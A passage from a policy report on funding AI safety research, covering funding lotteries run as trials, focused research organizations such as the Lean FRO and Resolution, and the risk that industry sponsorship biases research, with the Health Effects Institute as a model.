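Funders also fear that a lottery would embarrass them. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, quotes an Australian agency employee: "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing." Casadevall and Fang agree in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (2016) that politics is a major barrier. Admitting uncertainty should be easier in a new field, where few people expect reviewers to know which methods will work.

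### Using the draw as an experiment

A lottery's second use, which may be worth more to a young field than the first, is to measure the effect of funding. The lottery picks winners at random, so comparing them with the losers avoids selection effects. Barnett pointed this out in 2016, but warned that New Zealand's small scheme might need a decade to produce a clear answer.

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, made that comparison with 88 researchers, followed for 3.8 years on average. According to the Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford, which is now working with the British Academy on a larger study, winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% range of 0.67 to 1.39. For citations the ratio was 1.06, with a range of 0.79 to 1.43. The grants could therefore have cut publications by a third or raised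 them by 39%. The centre calls the findings inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

The width of that range shows how large a useful trial must be. With 88 people, the researchers had an 80% chance (the usual standard) of detecting an effect only if grants raised publications by at least 68% or so. If output varies as much elsewhere, detecting a 50% increase would take about 145 people, and a 20% increase about 720. One round of the British Academy's scheme has some 770 people in the draw, roughly enough to detect a 20% increase. But a £10,000 grant that pays no salary may well raise output by less than that, so the Academy will need to combine several rounds.

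### A trial for a small field

Multi-agent safety can't supply 720 applicants soon, but a funder could ask a question that needs fewer, such as whether a starter grant keeps newcomers in the field. Suppose 30% of fundable newcomers would still be working on interacting agents after three years without a grant. This is a guess, and a funder should replace it with data from past applicants. If p is the share who stay without a grant and q the share who stay with one, the number needed in each group is about:

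n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share who stay with a grant | Grants needed | Total people in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 353 | 706 |
| 50% | About 90 | 180 |
| 60% | About 40 | 80 |

A realistic target is the middle row. A funder could make 30 grants of $30,000 in each of three rounds, from pools of 60 acceptable applicants, at a cost of $2.7 million. With two rounds a year, the last results would arrive about four years after the first draw. The trial would work roughly like this:

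1. Reviewers reject weak proposals and fund the few outstanding ones directly. Neither group counts in the comparison.
2. Before the draw, everyone left agrees to let the funder follow their work. Asking afterwards would probably lose many of the disappointed.
3. The funder draws separately among students and established researchers, so that one group doesn't take most of the grants by luck.
4. Three years later, someone who doesn't know who won checks which applicants are still publishing or employed in the field, using a definition fixed in advance.

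The main threat to the trial is that losers will find money elsewhere, which is quite likely while AI safety is well funded. If a quarter of losers got an equally useful grant from another funder, 35% of losers would stay instead of 30%. The trial would then need about 166 grants instead of 90. Letting losers enter the next draw causes the same problem. The funder could ask them to wait, or count everyone by the result of their first draw and accept a larger trial.

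Even a successful trial would measure only the grants' effect on applicants in the middle group. It couldn't measure the effect on the outstanding people funded directly, or the value of one exceptional testbed that everyone else adopted.

A funder that dislikes leaving half the acceptable applicants with nothing could support them all and randomize the kind of support. For example, half might get $30,000 for one year and the other half $90,000 over three. This would compare two funding structures directly, which none of the New Zealand, British or German lotteries does. But the difference in outcomes between two grants is usually smaller than between a grant and no grant, so several funders would probably have to run the same trial together to detect it.

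## Focused research organizations: Convergent Research and Resolution

A funder who backs a focused research organization (FRO) puts tens of millions of dollars into one full-time team and commits to it for years, whereas a lottery spreads the money over many small awards. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has launched about a dozen FROs since 2021. The nearest large equivalent in AI safety is Resolution, an alignment non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, which announced a $160 million grant in July 2026.

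### Work that falls between institutions

The idea came out of brain mapping. Researchers in Ed Boyden's lab kept trying to start large mapping projects but found little support for medium-sized engineering teams (MIT, 2025). Sam Rodriques, a doctoral student there, proposed a new kind of non-profit at the end of his 2019 thesis. Adam Marblestone, a colleague, then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same gap.

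In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) attributes the gap to incentives. Universities reward publications, which discourages big team projects that may not produce any. Companies need revenue, so they avoid building things that everyone can use for free. Wu was writing for the Federation of American Scientists, which works with Convergent to promote FROs, but the argument also fits the TREC search contests.

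A less obvious example is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In 2023 its users needed clearer error messages, better documentation and a way to avoid slow builds. A doctoral student can't easily write a thesis about improving error messages, and a company can't charge much for software that is already free. A project grant might pay for one new feature, but seldom for years of maintenance.

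Marblestone founded Convergent with Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps of this kind, and say that most research doesn't need an FRO.

### From founding to closure

Convergent looks for bottlenecks through interviews, workshops and open calls, and drops projects that an ordinary laboratory or company could do. A typical FRO gets $20 million to $50 million for three to seven years and employs 10 to 30 people full time. At the midpoints of those ranges, an FRO with 20 people would spend $35 million over five years, or about $350,000 per person per year including equipment and overheads.

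Each FRO is a subsidiary of Convergent, which sits on its board, deals with its funders and can push for a change of strategy or leadership. The founders are usually scientists, and some find it hard to make quick decisions or release a product before it feels finished. Convergent now advises them to work with an executive coach and to hire managers from industry early.

The approach to milestones has changed most. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a *Nature* comment by the model's founders, proposed fixed targets such as a tenfold improvement in measurement resolution. Many early FROs copied DARPA's practice of writing such numbers into contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could choose the right numbers years in advance. FROs now keep their final aim fixed but revise their near-term goals several times a year. At go/no-go points, a team tests whether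 the project still makes sense and may abandon it.

This is probably a better way to run research, but it's harder for outsiders to check, because a team that keeps revising its goals can nearly always report that it is meeting them. Marblestone and Gamick don't name any FRO that has stopped at a go/no-go point.

An FRO is supposed to plan from the start for how it will end. A foundation, a public body or a company can take over its tool, and each FRO has a committee of outside experts to help find an organization to do this. The first few FROs were reaching this stage in late 2025.

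### What the FROs have produced

Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. That averages about $33 million for each of a dozen organizations, although some of the money pays for Convergent's own work.

The reported results are mostly tools. E11 Bio wants to make maps of brain wiring a hundred times cheaper, and has used its new method on part of a mouse's hippocampus. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute has described ways to analyse proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. Cultivarium has released software that predicts from a microbe's genome how to grow it in the laboratory.

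These reports come from the FROs and from Convergent. Marblestone told MIT that no other kind of organization could have released the tools, but nobody has tested that claim. He also said people should judge FROs over about ten years, and the oldest are only five years old.

### The Lean FRO in detail

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and ten years later he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent. They gave themselves five years to make Lean faster, easier to use and better documented, and planned to hand it to a foundation like those that support Linux and the Rust programming language.

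The Lean FRO chose several measures of progress at the start, including active users, university courses and the time needed to check a million lines of code. The most interesting is the overhead factor, the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. In 2023 it was often above 20. Unlike a user count, it doesn't improve just because the subject becomes more popular. The FRO's published history lists installs, courses and prizes, but not the overhead factor.

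The team hired 11 people in its first year. Breitner, one of the developers, later listed 22 members in a talk. At Convergent's typical cost per person, a team that size would spend nearly $8 million a year, though a software group may well cost less because it needs no laboratory. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports a $5 million donation to the FRO in 2025 and another $5 million for Lean's library of formalized mathematics. The largest single donation came from Amazon in July 2026, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization*. Amazon also employs de Moura.

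With this money, the FRO has released a new compiler, new tools for automating parts of proofs and software for writing mathematical documents. The FRO reports that more than 50 university courses had used Lean by May 2025, and that people had installed Lean's main editing software over 100,000 times by September 2025. AI companies have become important users. Google DeepMind used Lean for its silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean.

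How much of this is due to the FRO is much less clear. MIT's article says the FRO released the language in 2024, but Lean's first official release was in 2014, and work on the current version began in 2018. Lean also had a large community before the FRO existed, as the dates in its own history show:

| Members of the Lean chat forum | Date reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | November 2021 | 45 months |
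| Next 5,000 | September 2024 | 34 months, the last 14 with the FRO |

Growth sped up, but not dramatically, and AI companies' interest in mathematics was rising at the same time. The FRO's engineering probably helped make Lean useful to AI companies, because large automated projects need fast and reliable software. But Convergent chose a tool that was already succeeding, a selection effect like HHMI's choice of star biologists.

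### Why the comparison is so weak

FROs are few and varied, and they are described mostly by their founders, who pick the successes to report. Nobody has followed a control group. A researcher could at least compare Lean's growth since 2023 with that of an older proof system that had no FRO, such as Isabelle.

Britain offers a better opportunity to compare teams with and without FRO funding. Convergent and ARIA received nearly 100 applications for a programme to develop new FROs and chose five founding teams for a six-month residency. Two of the five had become FROs by April 2026. The other three had passed the same selection, so their later work would show something about what happens to such ideas without FRO money. Five teams would only provide case studies, but these would still improve on the present evidence.

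University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study of these teams in December 2025. Gemma Milne leads it in partnership with Convergent's UK arm, using interviews and documents to examine how the teams form and whether British eligibility rules hinder them. The university's page gives no findings so far. The study should explain how FROs start, but it doesn't compare them with other ways of spending the money, and the partnership gives Convergent an interest in the results.

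### Expansion in Britain and the United States

Convergent Research (2026) announced the two British FROs on 21 April. Meridial received an initial £14 million from ARIA for a microscope system that tracks connections between brain cells in living animals. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. The residency had also included a team working on hardware to help govern AI, but neither new organization works on that. A separate government programme supports a third British FRO, Bind Research, which studies proteins that are hard to target with drugs.

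The US government's version is larger and slower. In December 2025 the NSF asked for comments on a programme called Tech Labs. AIP, a US physics organization that tracks science policy, reported that the NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. Instead, in May the NSF renamed the programme X-Labs, promised $1.5 billion over ten years and invited the first proposals. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* said the planning phase would start in December 2026. The NSF programme page still listed no awards in early December, and CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* lists a February deadline for further proposals.

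Under the NSF rules, a team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of planning. If it passes a review, it can receive up to $50 million a year for another two to three years. At $50 million a year, the whole $1.5 billion would support only ten teams for three years.

The rules require each team to control its own budget, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and to be able to make decisions "in days not weeks". But the NSF ties most of the money to measurable technical milestones, the approach that Convergent found too rigid. Routine quarterly payments won't cover all of a large team's salaries, so a team that misses its milestones could have trouble paying its staff, which gives it a reason to propose easy ones. The NSF tries to counter this by asking for risky milestones, letting teams renegotiate them and accepting that good teams will miss some.

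X-Labs also differ from FROs in that the NSF wants them to produce technologies that private investors will take over, while an FRO often gives its product away. None of the five topics announced so far concerns AI safety; they include quantum devices, scientific instruments and AI for physical systems. The extra money may not expand American science overall. Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’*, notes that the NSF's core budget faced a proposed cut of 55% when the programme began.

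### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution, which absorbed the early Manifund grantee Timaeus, began work in June 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The award is about 40% of what Convergent has raised for all its FROs since 2021.

Resolution aims to find stronger grounds for believing that an advanced AI system will behave as people intend. It plans to combine theory with careful experiments and to use AI for much of the theoretical work. Finding out why alignment is hard would also count as a result. Its budget covers researchers and computing power, but not training large models, and includes a small fund for grants to others.

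Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and up to $52 million more, depending on hiring and the team's computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant, less time than the Alignment Project planned for deciding on far smaller grants.

| | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Labs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One tool, dataset or method | A new platform technology | Better-founded alignment, or evidence of why it is hard |
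| Money | Usually $20–50 million in total | Up to $1.5 million, then up to $50 million a year | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Length | Three to seven years | About three to four years, then possible renewal | No end date announced |
| Main test along the way | Go/no-go points and changing goals | Measured technical milestones | Hiring and computing needs, for the last $52 million |
| Funders | Preferably several | The NSF, with outside partners welcome | One at the start |
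| Planned ending | Another body takes over the product | Outside support or a new structure | None; it expects to grow |

Like an FRO, Resolution is a non-profit with full-time staff who work closely together. But it has no single product to deliver and no endpoint that anyone could define in advance. It is closer to an HHMI appointment for a whole organization.

The last $52 million, about a third of the grant, therefore depends on inputs instead of results. This makes some sense in a field with few experienced people, because Coefficient Giving can hold money back if Resolution can't find enough good staff. It also avoids distorting the research with artificial targets. But hiring enough staff doesn't show whether their work is any good. DARPA's early AI managers had the same problem with the groups they funded.

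Resolution does have one advantage over those groups. It argues that theory can be independently checked in more ways than work aimed at higher test scores, and software such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. But such software can't confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, or that the theorem matters. Coefficient Giving will still need outside experts to judge those questions, and Resolution may employ many of the people best able to do so.

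Having one funder made the grant fast, but it leaves Resolution exposed if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities. Convergent prefers to gather most of an FRO's budget from several funders at the start, because it found raising money halfway through especially hard. Resolution intends to look for other funders once it has results to show them.

Resolution's effect on the size of the field depends on where its staff come from. The field gains nearly all the mathematicians and engineers it hires from outside safety research, but people who leave other safety groups add only whatever they do better at Resolution. A list of new staff and their previous jobs would settle most of this question within a year.

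### Would a multi-agent testbed make a good FRO?

A testbed for interacting agents is broadly the kind of project that suits a focused research organization. It needs steady engineering, it is most useful when everyone can use it, and researchers would get too little credit from a single paper to justify years of maintenance. University groups that study bargaining or shared resources could use it instead of building their own simulators, and government institutes could use it to examine agents from several companies.

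The number of users is a bigger worry. Lean had more than 5,000 people on its forum before its FRO began, while a new testbed would start with no users and serve a much smaller field. If the FRO builds what interests its own engineers, it may produce an excellent platform that nobody else needs.

Whether the target is settled enough depends on which part of the testbed one means. The basic machinery is fairly clear. It should run agents from different developers together, record what they do, repeat a run with one agent replaced, and preserve old agents for later comparison. A team could set milestones for this, for example:

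- A researcher can add a new model in less than a day.
- A run with 1,000 agents costs less than $500.
- An unconnected group repeats a published result within its stated margin of error.
- Ten outside groups publish work that uses the platform within three years.

The numbers are only illustrations, but a funder could check each one. A funder could not yet set a similarly checkable target for "safe" behaviour by a group of agents, because whether cooperation is good or bad depends on the setting, and researchers haven't agreed on how to score many of the other harms. An FRO that had to fix its scenarios in the first year could therefore spend the next four refining scenarios that turn out to be the wrong ones.

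The field's questions will also change, as the Lean FRO's did. In its roadmap for the six months from September 2026, the Lean FRO (2026) stopped planning a year ahead because its field was changing too fast. Users had often requested a debugger, a tool for finding programming errors, but the FRO decided not to build one because AI agents were already good at finding those errors. It put more work into tools that let AI agents use Lean. The FRO could change its plans this much because checking a proof is useful whether a person or a machine wrote it.

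A testbed could get some of the same protection by keeping the machinery separate from the scenarios and letting outside groups write and replace the scenarios. This would also reduce the risk that one well-funded platform determines what the whole field studies. But if most agents moved from exchanging text to operating computers and making payments, the team would have to rebuild much of the recording system too.

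Money is an obstacle. At $350,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay for six people for almost five years, and a normal FRO is much larger. The NSF can't easily fill the gap, because its X-Labs rules exclude proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed. ARIA is already paying for its Arena, so a second platform would make sense only if it covered harms that the Arena's security contests leave out, or supplied software that both could use.

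The cheapest way to find out is to start small. Marblestone and Gamick want more funding that lets a team tackle its first few problems before anyone commits to a full FRO, and the NSF's planning phase is similar. About $1.5 million would pay four people for a year to build a rough version. The funder could then continue only if, say, three groups with no ties to the builders had used it for research they already wanted to do. Otherwise, the funder would lose $1.5 million instead of $30 million, and the code would still be available to others.

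Before paying for the full team, the funder should also know who will run the testbed afterwards. A dataset can sit on a server for years, but someone has to keep adding new models to a testbed and keep the old ones working. Six people to do this would cost about $2 million a year at the same rate. A government AI institute could take on this work, as NIST does for text search, but it would have to agree early enough to influence the design.

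## Industry money and the choice of research questions

A multi-agent testbed would need agents to run, and AI companies own most of the good ones. These companies can also easily afford to pay outsiders to study their agents. But company money can distort research. Results may flatter the sponsor more than the evidence supports. Researchers may report their findings honestly but avoid questions that are awkward for the sponsor. The sponsor may also keep sound results and data to itself. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from medicine, food and university science.

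### Favourable results in drug studies

The best evidence on results is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

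Poor technique doesn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the standard checks miss, as when a company runs a flawless trial but compares its drug with a weak rival. Companies may also choose to test drugs they already have good reason to expect to work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

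Some estimates from food research are much larger. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to reach conclusions favouring meat products. Few of the studies had such ties, so this figure is probably less reliable than Cochrane's.

The same thing could easily happen in multi-agent research. Since an agent's score depends on its opponents, a sponsor could get a good result by suggesting cooperative ones. The paper's numbers would all be correct, and an independent team could reproduce them.

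### Questions that suit the sponsor

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how companies affect the questions researchers ask. Nineteen of the articles showed that companies favour research on things they can sell (University of Sydney, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed*, 2018). Food companies, for instance, tend to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, and neglect studies of whole diets.

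Another seven articles used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies used conferences and committees to promote research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The other ten drew on researchers' accounts of their own experience. Researchers who took company money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses.

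Coca-Cola is a well-known example. In a separate review of research funded by Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars, more than 40% of the studies concerned physical activity. Each of these studies may have been sound, but together they drew attention to lack of exercise as a cause of obesity and away from sugary drinks.

This evidence is weaker than Cochrane's. Comparing topics at one point in time can't show whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people who already had those interests. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies have reached different conclusions about whether commercial ties skew academic agendas, and that people may not notice what influences their choices. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, though they come from industries with unusually bad records.

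Disclosing who paid for a paper, the usual remedy, does little about industry's influence on the choice of research questions, because readers can't learn from a disclosure which papers were never written. Disclosure doesn't work very well against biased results either. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Sunita Sah said that people either ignore disclosures or discount the research inconsistently, even when the wording is clear.

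### When researchers lose public money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were funding more of it. Babina, He and colleagues studied what happens after cuts like this one in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023). They linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and tax data for 2001 to 2017, with about 18,000 people in the main sample. They then compared researchers in narrow fields where federal money had suddenly dropped by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cut.

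| Outcome | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being named as inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down by about 80% of the average |

The missing publications were mostly basic research that other scientists would have cited heavily, while the extra patents tended to be lower quality. Federal grants usually left researchers free to use and share their results, but companies' contracts gave the sponsor broad rights. When a private firm owned a patent from this research, that firm had funded the work in more than 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% if owners and funders were matched at random.

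Having less money may explain some of the lost papers, but it wouldn't explain why patenting doubled, so the change of funder probably mattered too. The publication data come from PubMed, a medical database, and AI safety researchers seldom patent anything. In AI, a company is more likely to restrict research through a contract that gives the researcher access to a model and the company a say over the paper.

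### What AI companies publish on safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since 2022. In three areas, including multi-agent safety, they found few or no papers and didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to do research. They warned that these areas might progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities.

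A company might neglect research on how its AI agents interact with those of other companies. When agents from two companies push up prices together, each company is responsible for only part of the harm, and neither can fix it alone. A company has more reason to fund research on honesty, because a more honest model is a better product to sell.

Interest has grown since then. Google DeepMind is helping to fund the June 2026 multi-agent call, so the forecast about incentives may have been too pessimistic for at least one company. But the call funds outside researchers, and a new count of papers would show whether the companies' own research has changed.

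Strauss, Moure and colleagues covered far more papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities.

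Strauss and colleagues also searched the larger set for keywords linked to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They criticize companies severely because only 4% of company papers contained these words, but the figure for universities was just 6%. Companies also devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did, 16% compared with 12%. Commercial motives therefore can't fully explain why so few papers cover these subjects. University researchers may avoid them because they have no data from real users, or because their field rewards other work.

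The difference is clearer for some topics. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, with credit for joint papers divided among their authors. That is a ratio of nearly seven to one, compared with a little over two to one for generative AI papers overall. These numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss some papers. The search terms didn't cover interactions between agents, so the results don't show whether multi-agent safety is still neglected.

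Companies can shape a field without funding anyone else. Their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for universities' papers, so a student looking for a topic will probably come across the companies' priorities first. Companies can also shape the field by withholding research. Strauss and colleagues report a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024, which may partly reflect a decision to keep research from competitors.

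### What companies can supply

Refusing all company money and help would also distort the field. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power, which independent researchers often can't get. It also says that companies have no advantage in many other useful kinds of research.

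Companies also know what happens after release. According to Strauss and colleagues, only they have records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. A university group without this information has to guess which failures are common. It might spend two years studying a form of collusion that never occurs in practice and miss a common one.

Multi-agent research often needs records from more than one company. If a buyer's agent from one company negotiates with a seller's agent from another, each company normally sees only its own agent's side. A researcher studying the whole exchange would need both companies' records. The companies may be reluctant to show these to each other, but might be more willing to give them to an institution they both trust.

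### How the Health Effects Institute works

The American car industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up such an institution after a 1977 law required manufacturers to test the health effects of vehicle emissions. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side used research to defend its own position. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed that there must be a better way. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) opened in 1980, and Greenbaum later became its president.

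The EPA and the manufacturers are supposed to share the cost of HEI's main research programme equally. The institute's rules limit what either side gets for its money:

1. Both sponsors approve the members of the board. The board then appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without asking them.
2. Every five years HEI writes a research plan. Sponsors can suggest priorities, as can scientists and environmental groups.
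3. The research committee chooses studies by open competition. Its members can't work for the EPA or a core industry sponsor.
4. The review committee, which has no part in the research, examines each final report. HEI publishes the report with the committee's commentary, whether the findings are positive or negative.
5. Researchers can also publish in journals at any time without HEI's input.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has funded more than 350 studies, according to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). It takes no position on policy because its board fears that if it did, people would see its later studies as attempts to defend that position.

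These rules protect results and publication better than they protect the choice of questions. Sponsors can't suppress a finding, but they help set the priorities and can stop paying if they dislike the plan. The EPA's share of the funding is the main limit on their influence, since a regulator and the companies it regulates usually want different questions answered.

### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

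HEI's best-known test came from a study it hadn't funded. In the 1970s Harvard researchers began following 8,111 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society found a similar pattern among 552,138 adults, with a 17% gap. When the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997, industry and members of Congress questioned the findings. Some critics demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

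Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organize an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. People from the interested parties advised on the questions at the start, and a separate panel reviewed the finished work (HEI, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, 2000).

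Krewski's team audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. They found a 28% difference in death rates for the Six Cities study, close to the original 26%, and 18% for the Cancer Society study, close to the original 17%. They then tried other statistical methods and added factors the original researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths generally remained, but it weakened when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when they included sulphur dioxide. They concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

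Both sides had reason to accept this result. Companies had paid half of HEI's usual budget, yet the reanalysis supported a regulation that many in industry opposed. It also reported complications that the EPA might have preferred to leave out. This is only one case, though, and HEI naturally presents it as a success.

### Criticisms of the institute

HEI has also faced complaints that it helps its sponsors. In *The Little Engine That Could*, a writer for AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, charged that HEI had "overhyped" evidence that exhaust from newer diesel engines doesn't cause cancer. The criticism is about how HEI presented a result, which good rules for selecting studies can't control.

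A broader objection is that such partnerships work only in some industries. At the National Academies workshop, Gary Ruskin of the campaign group U.S. Right to Know called them a "nonstarter" in food and chemicals. He said corporate documents show that Coca-Cola and other food companies promoted partnerships to manage public debate and limit regulation. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, argued at the same event that transparency alone doesn't guarantee independence, and that independent researchers and funders need control throughout the research. HEI largely but not fully meets her standard, because its sponsors approve the board.

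HEI's balance of funding has also shifted. Its *Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA still supplied just over half of all income, because it more than doubled its payments for a separate energy programme to $5.1 million. But if EPA support for the air pollution research doesn't recover, HEI will depend more on companies for that work.

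The report also lists the energy programme's peer reviewers for 2025, who include people from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, which both fund HEI, and one person from the EPA. The list doesn't show what they reviewed, and industry experts can catch real mistakes. Even so, their inclusion seems to conflict with the claim that sponsors have no part in reviewing research.

### Could AI safety copy it?

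An AI version of HEI would start with some disadvantages. Car makers had a reason to fund HEI because they had a legal duty to study emissions, but AI companies have no obvious equivalent duty to study interactions between agents. HEI can also find plenty of air pollution experts who don't work for a car maker. In multi-agent safety, a rule against company ties would exclude many of the qualified people, so the institute might need to borrow reviewers from economics or computer security.

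Access to data would be harder too, because AI companies hold the records that outsiders want to check. In the Six Cities case, it was companies that wanted to check records held by a university. Scientists could also measure air pollution without a car maker's permission, but an AI company can withdraw access to its model at any time.

HEI's method could still work in reverse, with several companies giving one independent team access to records of their agents' interactions with each other. The team would publish its findings but not users' data or commercial secrets. The companies would have to commit to this, preferably for several years, before anyone knew the results. Strauss and colleagues propose something similar, with limited samples for approved researchers, deeper access for auditors and legal protection for participating companies.

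HEI's income is about $13 million a year, more than the entire 2026 multi-agent call. But a funder could adopt HEI's most useful rules, separate committees and a written right to publish, at very little cost and without building an institution of that size.

### Safeguards on company money in AI safety

AI safety funders have adopted some of these rules, but few of their schemes have all of them.

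| Source of money | Who sets the topics | Who selects | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | HEI, after consulting sponsors and others | An independent committee | No sponsor |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | UK AISI | UK AISI, through its existing process | OpenAI announced no rule |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | Unclear |
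| Anthropic's fellowship | Anthropic's mentors and the fellows | Anthropic | Unclear, though Anthropic wants fellows to publish |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | The foundation | Unclear |

Of the company schemes, OpenAI's $7.5 million gift has the strongest protection against sponsor influence. The money paid for additional projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed, so applicants couldn't easily have tailored their proposals to please OpenAI. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant, and OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection process.

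Funders in the coalition could score applications themselves. OpenAI's statement suggests it didn't, but AISI could settle this by publishing who scored each application. It could also release the grant terms that cover publication of results, which OpenAI didn't mention in its announcement. In any later round, applicants would know that OpenAI might be a funder again, and some would probably avoid subjects that embarrass the company.

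The AI Safety Fund is less separate from its industry funders than HEI is. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, set it up in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now runs a fund for independent research on their products, though this doesn't show that the fund's choices became worse. HEI's committees are a permanent part of the institute, so it can't lose its independence just because a contractor closes.

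Company fellowships give the sponsor the most influence, though they may also help the recipient most. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in late 2024, it planned to have its own researchers mentor the fellows and wanted each fellow to help write a paper. This trains people quickly because the mentors know the current problems, but it also means the company teaches newcomers which problems matter. Google's PhD fellows stay at their universities, which should give them more freedom, but the program isn't designed to build a safety field.

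The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, could soon outspend all of these schemes. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and expects to eventually spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research. One per cent of that $25 billion would be 25 times the cost of the multi-agent call.

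The foundation chose four initial areas for its resilience work: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Some AI companies have faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so the foundation evidently doesn't avoid every subject that is awkward for the industry. Multi-agent safety could fit under model safety, but Zaremba describes model safety in terms of how individual systems behave. He also calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, but doesn't explain how the foundation will choose them or protect their right to publish. An institution that tests OpenAI's models with money from OpenAI's owner would need the selection process and its right to publish set out in writing.

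### When one philanthropy dominates

A field that avoids company money can end up dependent on one charity, which in AI safety would probably be Coefficient Giving. Even if its staff have excellent judgement, they can't judge every subject well, and its 2025 call for proposals leaned towards topics its evaluators already knew.

Having more funders helps an unusual proposal only if the funders sometimes disagree. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of backing the proposal. With four funders that judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), but it stays close to 20% if all four rely on the same advisers.

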